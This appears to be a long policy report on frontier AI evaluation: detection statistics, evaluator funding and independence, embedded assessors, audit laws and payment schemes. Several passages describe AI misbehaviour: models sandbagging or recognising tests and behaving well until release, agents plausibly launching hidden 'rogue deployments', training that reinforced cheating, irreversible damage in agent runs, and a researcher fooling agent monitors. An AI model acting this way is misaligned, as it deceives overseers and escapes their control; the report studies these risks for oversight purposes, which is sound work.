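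*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used simulated scores to test whether its method could detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. The method raised false alarms often enough that the paper recommends using it only to flag cases for further investigation.

It is best to reproduce an alarming result before acting on it, if the delay is safe. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that a model has a capability by 1/ε, where ε is the procedure's false-alarm rate. At a rate of 5%, the odds rise twentyfold.

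### If new tests share old weaknesses

The model assumes that new tests succeed or fail independently of old ones. Four independent tests that each have a 50% chance of detecting a danger will all miss it about 6% of the time. If the four tests instead use the same faulty agent software and fail for the same reason, they will all miss it 50% of the time. The formula understates the chance of a miss when tests share weaknesses, and evaluators then gain more from a test built differently than from another of the same kind.

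Repeating a test helps only when the first run missed the danger by chance. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 caused irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task, so a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time. The chance that ten independent runs would all miss it is 18%. But if the test had given the agent a tool that couldn't cause the damage, every run would have missed it. The experiment measured harmful accidents rather than a dangerous capability.

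### If nobody knows the sensitivity

No one has measured r(y) for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues examined published evaluations from Apollo Research and METR but found no reliable way to convert the results into sensitivities. The percentages in the examples are therefore not forecasts. The comparison between testing plans still holds, because weaker coverage above a threshold makes a late or missed detection more likely whatever the true values are.

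Some evidence suggests that tests with a fixed token budget may increasingly understate what models can do as the models improve. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test that evaluators already run with large budgets. On 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

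Not knowing the sensitivity also makes it hard to choose a safety buffer, a margin that lets developers act before a model reaches the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that developers use buffers because they can't run evaluations constantly. They may define a buffer in months or in the computing used to train a model. In Bova and colleagues' model, a 95% chance of a warning by the time a system reaches the threshold requires a buffer of about 3/k levels, which is 1.5 levels for the stronger tests and 6 for the weaker ones. Six levels is more than the entire distance from 0 to the threshold, so acting earlier can't alone make up for poor tests.

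Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use the record of failures so far to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure, without assuming a sensitivity. The problem is like estimating the chance that the next animal in a survey will belong to an unseen species. Developers can check the limit after every run and stop once it is low enough, without invalidating the statistics. The method suits failures in ordinary use, because the limit applies to the mix of tasks the system will face after release, even if the test runs sample a different mix. It can't rule out an ability that only a skilled attacker would elicit.

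Kaur shows why a test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones can be more useful than a larger test. Suppose a procedure draws out harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to provide the same evidence, if a dangerous model answered harmfully once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model half as often. These rates are illustrative, but they suggest funding expert elicitation before more prompts.

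### If models hide what they can do

A model that recognises tests and underperforms on purpose could make them all fail together. Suppose a model hides its ability on a random half of the stronger tests. Sensitivity falls from 2 to 1, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to only 0.7%. If there is instead a 50% chance that the model hides its ability on every test, the chance of a miss is 50%, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

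*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) makes a similar point about misbehaviour. If a malicious model had a fixed 1% chance of misbehaving on each test, a thousand clean results would reduce the probability that a model is malicious from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious model could recognise every test and behave well until release, the probability would stay at 50%.

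There is still little evidence that models often hide dangerous abilities. If they do, finding a dangerous ability in a test is still good evidence of danger, but finding none is only as reassuring as the evidence that the model was trying.

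## Who pays for evaluations now

Outside evaluators add most when their tests don't share the weaknesses of the developer's own, and for that they need some independence. Independence has four parts:

- who pays for the evaluator's staff, computing and test environments
- who chooses the evaluator
- who decides which model the evaluator may test, for how long and with what information
- who decides what the public gets to read

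An evaluator can be independent of AI companies in some ways and still depend on them in others. British taxpayers fund AISI, so no AI company can cut its budget. But OpenAI cooperates with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, under voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). SecureBio was free to say publicly how rushed its test of Astra was, but it could not extend the test.

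A developer's own evaluation team depends on its employer in all four respects. It also has the best access to the model, which is one reason so much testing happens inside the companies.

### What 75 system cards show

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper, traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to its evaluator and funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The remaining 166 or so average about two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from a developer whose models they help evaluate.

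A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds these evaluators, and the funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. This makes outside evaluation fragile. If one large donor lost interest in biology, several evaluators might have to drop their biology tests in the same year. Evaluators who share a donor may also neglect the same dangers, because the donor decides which proposals to support.

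The study can only count what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses any test that a developer leaves out of its system card and any payment that both sides keep private. Even a fairly open evaluator may keep some of this information confidential. METR, for example, sorts information about its funding and its relationships with AI companies into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

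The 68% is also a share of evaluations, not money or effort. A quiz that a program grades in an afternoon counts as much as a laboratory trial that takes eight weeks. The share of spending that goes to outsiders could therefore be much higher or lower than 32%.

The line between internal and outside work is also not always clear. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists biology tests in an Anthropic system card that came from SecureBio, the research organisation FutureHouse and the company Faculty.ai. When a developer runs a test that an outsider designed, the developer still controls how much effort goes into drawing out the model's abilities.

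### Where the outside money comes from

Published figures are scattered and measure different things. The figures in the table come from METR's *Updates*, a call for proposals by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), the charity Founders Pledge, and LMArena (2026), a company whose users compare chatbots' answers.

| Payer | Recipient | Amount | What the figure covers |
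|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | METR | About $71 million | Commitments made in the six months to August 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy | Various evaluation projects | $0.2 million to $5 million each | Typical grants lasting six months to two years, with applications due by April 2025 |
| British government | Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI | £100 million | Funding announced in 2023 |
| Founders Pledge | Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month project for the EU AI Office |
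| Investors | LMArena | $150 million | One funding round in January 2026 |

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR now lists many other supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI.

METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether. Nine months later it announced $71 million in commitments, though donors may spread that over several years. Money no longer seems to be METR's tightest constraint. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising.

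Smaller groups can afford much less. Human baselines for 20 tasks of 145 hours each would cost about $440,000 if three people attempted each task at $50 an hour. A $200,000 grant would pay for less than half of that. A $5 million grant would cover it easily but would still run out within about two years.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that a time-limited project grant can pay for a good evaluation but is poorly suited to keeping evaluators in place. Models need to be tested again when their developers update them, and a team that breaks up after every project can't build up expertise. The paper finds no organisation in Africa that has all three of a permanent evaluation team, its own computing and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's AI safety institute comes closest, lacking only the computing. Dangerous capability testing also needs continuity, since someone must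 maintain a cyber range and remember why earlier models failed on it.

Philanthropy also supports government testing. An earlier round of Open Philanthropy grants helped fund benchmarks such as the hacking test Cybench and the biology test LAB-Bench. The British and American institutes later used both to test models before release. Founders Pledge paid Apart Research to run manipulation tests for the EU AI Office, which needed them before its new enforcement powers took effect. The AI Office itself pays METR under a technical assistance contract, which provides a small part of METR's income.

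These arrangements get useful tests built sooner than public funding might. But they leave a regulator relying on donors for some of the evidence it needs to enforce the law, and the donors can stop funding the tests next year.

Investors prefer evaluators with a product to sell. LMArena raised more than twice as much in one round as METR did in six months. LMArena measures how well models do at useful work such as programming and law. It sells these evaluations to AI developers, who use the results to improve their products, and to other businesses. By December 2025, its customers were using the service at a rate of more than $30 million a year. Tests for dangerous capabilities have no such obvious market. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable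 business model.

Developers also pool money through industry bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, helped pay for the Cambridge laboratory trial with 153 novices. Pooling makes an evaluator less dependent on any single company, but every company in the pool may still dislike the same result.

### Whether to take a developer's money

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. But it uses a significant number of free tokens from AI companies for evaluations and for its other research and engineering.

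Those tokens are probably a small part of what METR depends on. It runs each agent about eight times on each of its 228 tasks, or about 1,824 runs per model. At $48 a run, the average for *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, that would cost about $88,000. METR's other uses of free tokens could add a lot to this, but an organisation with $71 million in commitments could pay for many such tests itself.

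METR couldn't buy early access to an unreleased model, because developers don't sell it. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring of 2026 and received non-public information about how the companies used them. Any of the four could have refused. METR has disclosed that its free use of models and its work with unreleased ones both give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies, NPR reports.

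The rule protects METR from losing income when it publishes something unwelcome, but METR could still lose the access that makes its work valuable.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, takes the opposite approach to payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price. As safeguards, it won't accept payment that depends on the result, or other grants and investments from a company it evaluates. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation, and refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

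There is a good case for charging developers, since they ought to pay to measure any risks they impose on other people. Donors' money could then fund tests that no developer would buy. But Apollo's safeguards can't remove its incentive to win another contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that an evaluator may come to rely on regular work from one company, and that its staff may own shares in a developer or later take a job there. They say research on financial auditing shows that such incentives bias findings in management's favour.

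On balance, METR's rule gives it more freedom than Apollo has, since a developer that withdrew access from Apollo would also stop paying it. The gap is smaller than it first appears, because METR can lose access too.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, several developers offered outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading company give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

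*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for outside testers to work inside AI companies, rather than remotely and shortly before a model's release, as most have done. Some risks depend on how a company uses a model internally, and outsiders can't judge those without access to the company's systems, documents and staff. Working on the developer's premises can also be more secure than sending sensitive material out.

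METR had already tried this on a small scale. In early 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors can read much of a real model's reasoning, and they would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that models at the time would find it very hard to do the same.

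In mid-September, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded partner. NPR notes that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to companies. This gives Accenture a commercial reason to want Anthropic's products to look safe, though its evaluators may still do careful work. The two firms' press releases didn't mention the possible conflict of interest.

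### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. The dispute that followed was partly about what a developer's staff may tell an outside evaluator.

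Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said the message to the remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

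OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. OpenAI also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited unnamed sources who said the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

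OpenAI kept the details of its investigation private, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. Either way, the episode probably made evaluators' work harder, because evaluators rely on employees to explain which records exist and what they mean. Employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to share will tend to say less, and Balesni said former colleagues were already afraid to speak.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. So far it hasn't, and METR was one of the four organisations it chose the following month.

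### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

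Depending on the task, the assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo is sending six people for four months, a great improvement on the four business days SecureBio had with Astra.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but argues that the programme gives evaluators less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Limits on whom assessors can talk to support his view. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays NPR's reporting, says assessors can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve management before speaking to anyone else. They also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.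 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

An approved list makes sense for protecting trade secrets, but it is a poor way to learn about problems that management doesn't know about or would rather not discuss. A bank supervisor might hear about such problems from a junior employee.

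Embedding also leaves a gap in testing for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. These areas all deserve attention, but money spent on them does not fund a defended cyber range or another laboratory trial.

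### Who decides what gets published

Apollo has published its terms with OpenAI, and thezvi quotes them. Apollo will write two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

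Stricter rules apply to information from conversations with employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its findings.

These terms are reasonable because readers will at least learn that something was removed. They still can't check whether it was a trade secret or something embarrassing.

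METR made a similar bargain for its spring report on the four companies. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR first gave each company a private report, then let the companies approve the non-public evidence it used. The published conclusions were still uncomfortable for the companies. METR found that AI agents working inside them plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

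In November, METR published a study of Anthropic suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes it as heavily redacted. The claim is important enough to deserve close checking, but the redactions make that difficult for anyone outside the two organisations.

### A test that hid its questions from the developer

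Evaluators also want to keep their test questions secret. If they test a model over the internet, as is usual, its developer receives the questions and could train the next model on them. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but they would need its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and developers almost never hand those over.

A pilot with Google in the summer of 2026 protected both sides. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions that Google couldn't see. The test worked in four steps:

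1. Google and AVERI agreed on the code that would run the test. Either could hide parts of its own code, provided that the hidden parts used only approved functions that couldn't send data out.
2. The model and the encrypted questions went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read.
3. The hardware produced a cryptographic record to show that the enclave was running the agreed code.
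4. AVERI alone decrypted the answers and graded them.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test in the same way, with its own private questions. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing required, according to measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia. Most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review.

The protection was incomplete. Some of Google's code was too complex to rebuild from approved parts, so AVERI accepted it without a full inspection. Google's own services also signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running, so AVERI had to trust the company it was testing to some extent.

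Keeping questions secret could keep expensive tests useful for longer. But the pilot used short prompts on a small model that fitted on one processor. A test on a cyber range would be much harder to keep secret, because the model would have to exchange commands with dozens of other machines for hours. Google DeepMind nevertheless expects this secrecy to matter most for hacking tests and government evaluations.

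The pilot also shows that an evaluator can be independent in some ways but not others. AVERI took no payment for the work, and its policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free model use from six of them. It controlled the questions and the grading, but Google decided whether to take part and which model to offer. AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report, and no scores were made public.

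### Whether dependence makes evaluators timid

Some critics think these arrangements make outside evaluators do more harm than good. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators do free testing for AI companies and get almost nothing in return. Companies decide when evaluators get access and what evaluators must keep confidential. The writer cites unnamed insiders who said they would lose access if they criticised a company publicly. The writer also objects that evaluation leaves the public to prove a model is dangerous, when companies should have to prove it is safe.

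Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff to oversee Anthropic and that its people are too close to those they would be checking. METR discloses that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would usually have to step aside.

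In comments on the ControlAI adviser's essay, one reader argued that lawmakers can regulate AI more easily if competent evaluators already exist, because the law then only has to make companies work with them. Another pointed out that financial regulators also hire from the firms they oversee, since few other people understand the work, and said it is fairer to judge evaluators by their decisions than by their friendships. But this reader thought the fear of losing access was a much better criticism.

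METR's record is evidence against the strongest version of the charge. Its finding about rogue deployments was unflattering, and it published flaws in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes a period when METR had only informal arrangements with developers, and its position has also improved since then.

If dependence does make evaluators timid, the effect may be hardest to notice in the questions they don't ask. METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI in advance on the scope of their investigation into the Hugging Face breach. MINT Research reports that the scope excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training and what could be done about it. Those questions matter most for preventing another breach, but the investigators did not cover them in their six days at OpenAI, though they did reconstruct the agents' message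 board from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI's own analysis, published on the same day as their report, found that training had reinforced complex cheating.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Donations and frank disclosure don't address this, because METR can promise to publish its findings but has no right of access.

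## Ways to pay for testing without letting the developer choose its judge

A law could give outside evaluators the right of access that METR lacks, but someone would still have to choose and pay them. Proposals for doing so differ in how much money they would raise, how independent the evaluators would be and how quickly they could respond to new models. They also differ in whether they would pay for shared test environments or only for single tests. Building a cyber range makes sense only if evaluators use it to test many models from several developers, and a contract to test one model seldom covers the cost.

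### What the rules require

No US federal law requires outside tests of AI models. Several bipartisan bills would require audits or evaluations, but none has become law, as Tam notes in the November 2026 overview *United States*. Some states have moved faster than Congress.

The table compares the main rules. It draws on summaries by two law firms, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. It also uses Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Koivula and Tlaie, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

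| Rule | Outside work it calls for | Who hires and pays |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act** | None, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors | The developer, if it uses any |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | A yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | The developer |
| **California's SB 813 and AB 1405** | None yet, but the state will develop standards for auditors and register them | Nobody, because the laws don't order any audits |
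| **Connecticut's pilot** | Optional certification by up to five approved bodies | Usually the developer |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Independent assessments in certain situations | The developer |
| **White House accord** | An external auditor by 31 December 2026, though the accord is voluntary | The company |

Illinois has the strictest state law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the version that the state Senate took up in May, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It entitles auditors to see any material they reasonably need, though the developer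 may forbid note-taking or require them to read documents at the developer's premises.

The White House accord has moved faster but relies on the companies' promises. On 3 December, the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. When the companies signed in September, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

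More rules may follow. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November California recommended further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what they will do about AI and that the states might act first.

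### Checking a promise and testing a model

An Illinois auditor has to check whether a developer followed the law and its own published safety framework. If the developer promises a written virology test in its framework and runs one, it has kept its promise, even if a laboratory trial would have revealed a danger the test missed. Nobody has to pay for that trial, and a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to promise less the next year.

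A capability test measures what the model can do, regardless of what the developer promised. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside verification, makes this distinction in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* and compares its proposal to an independent crash test. The comparison is good, but a crash test needs a track, a barrier and dummies before any car can be tested, and none of the rules in the table creates a fund to build the equivalent for AI.

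The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could partly close the gap. Introduced by two members of Congress in July 2026, it would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

Compliance audits can still reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised, and an auditor with access to unredacted documents may notice that a test was weak. But a legislature that wants a defended cyber range or another laboratory trial has to arrange for someone to build the range or run the trial.

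### When the developer hires its own verifier

Many American proposals would create a market of licensed private evaluators, known as independent verification organisations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government decides what outcomes it wants, licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems achieve them, and developers choose whether to take part. Ball (2025), then a fellow at Fathom, proposes rewarding participating developers with protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

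This arrangement has advantages. Developers have plenty of money, and a private firm can hire specialists and change its methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. Developers might also want certificates for commercial reasons. Miles Brundage, who founded the evaluation institute AVERI, suggested in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that large businesses might demand audits before they buy a model. Insurers and investors could demand them too.

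The main objection is that verifiers would compete for the business of the companies they judge. Suppose a client is worth $10 million to a verifier and will leave after a harsh report, while the verifier's licence is worth $100 million and will be revoked if the regulator catches it approving an unsafe model. The verifier can then expect to make more money by approving an unsafe model whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Standards can fall even if every verifier is honest, because developers can take their business to whichever one believes in lighter tests.

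Credit-rating agencies face a similar conflict of interest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Supporters of licensing reply that a verifier has a reputation to protect and that the government can revoke its licence. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the fraudulent accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen's reputation suffered only after Enron's fraud was exposed, and fear of that outcome hadn't stopped the firm from approving the accounts. If an AI model helps intruders break into a hospital, investigators may never learn which model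 it was, let alone which verifier approved it.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. A 1996 court order requires plants that could pollute heavily to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than taking the measurements cost.

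Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions that had to hire private auditors. They randomly moved about half of the plants (233, according to 3ie's *Truth telling third party audits and response*) to a new system with four changes:

- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
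- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new system reduced such false reports by 80%.

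Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread in the readings, and the dirtiest plants improved the most. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cut emissions because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. The regulator already imposed its harshest penalties on plants far over the limit.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

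### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old rules resemble those lawmakers are now writing for AI. Illinois forbids financial ties and payment that depends on the result, but a developer that dislikes its auditor can hire a different one the following year. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate after a set period, but Gujarat's audits were unreliable even with a three-year limit. Rotation may help, but it probably won't be enough while the audited company chooses the replacement.

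The rechecks are much harder to copy for AI. A pollution reading has a true value, so a second engineer who samples the same chimney should get a similar number, but AI has no such agreed measurement. A score also depends on the tester's effort, as GPT-4 Turbo's twentyfold improvement showed. If a second evaluator gets a higher score than the first, the first might have been lenient or just had less time. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

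Critics of the Illinois bill raised the same problem. An industry representative complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. A Republican leader had objected that an earlier version would have let his neighbour be an auditor. Lawmakers responded by requiring auditors to demonstrate competence, but they couldn't create an agreed way to measure danger by passing a law.

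Rerunning a test with the same model, software and environment can partly substitute for rechecks. It would catch an evaluator who invented or misreported results, but not one who honestly ran a weak test. To catch weak tests, a public body could pay a second evaluator to look for dangers that the first one missed. Finding a danger would show that the first evaluator had missed it, but finding none would reveal little about how well the first evaluator had done.

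A public body could also check evaluators by giving them a model with a hidden ability. It could ask a developer to train a harmless but unusual skill into a copy of a model, then count how many evaluators discover it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical scheme, in which whoever employs an auditor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. This check would be expensive, and evaluators might recognise the altered model. It would also measure how well they find planted skills, which may differ from how well they find real ones.

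Governments can also pay auditors in a way that rewards careful work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a game-theory model to study how to do this. If auditors are paid mainly for catching unsafe behaviour, they can end up with less reason to improve their methods, because good audits can make developers safer and leave less to catch. The paper recommends paying auditors by default and withholding the reward when there is evidence that they missed something they should have found.

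Assignment may also work less well when there are few developers and testers. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and perhaps only two or three outside groups could run a laboratory trial in virology. Assignment would still prevent the developer from choosing between those groups, but a group that expects to test the same developer every other year has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

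### Public assignment and compulsory insurance

The simplest way to apply the lesson from Gujarat is to have the developer pay while a public body picks the evaluator. The evaluator could then publish an unwelcome result without losing its next contract. The public body would also need to set the test's scope and minimum length, because otherwise the developer could accept a strict evaluator but give it only four days to test.

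A developer might reasonably object to showing its most valuable secrets to outside evaluators chosen by an official. The public body could reduce this risk by vetting evaluators' security in advance and letting developers object for specific reasons, such as an evaluator's shares in a rival. A larger weakness is that a fee for each test pays for little beyond that test, so it wouldn't provide a shared cyber range unless the public body charged extra and saved the money to build one.

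The Institute for Law & AI identifies the same conflict of interest but recommends compulsory liability insurance instead of public assignment of verifiers. If a model turns out to be dangerous, an insurer has to pay for the damage, while a lenient verifier can keep its fee. Insurers therefore have a reason to demand good tests and charge careless developers more.

This would work best for frequent, moderate losses that an insurer can price from experience, and worst for the disasters that dangerous capability tests are meant to prevent. Those disasters have little history to learn from, and an insurer, like a developer, could go bankrupt before it had paid for all the damage. Koivula and Tlaie also note that AI risks can be global, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt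 that these tools are enough.

Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against AI disasters. Developers of models above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run based on its risk, and independent experts would model the risks and carry out safety research for the programme. This avoids the problem of an insurer going bankrupt, but the government would have to estimate the risk before training begins, when there is no model to test. Trout suggests basing the fee on effective compute, which measures the computing used in training and adjusts for improvements in efficiency. That is practical, but the developer of a model trained mainly on hacking would pay the same as the developer of a harmless model with the same effective compute.

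### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a single fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. Five such companies would provide $50 million to $250 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and evaluators would have a protected way to report interference.

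Unlike separate contracts, a fund like this could pay for a cyber range once, keep it secret from every developer and use it on all their models. It could also keep engineers employed between model releases.

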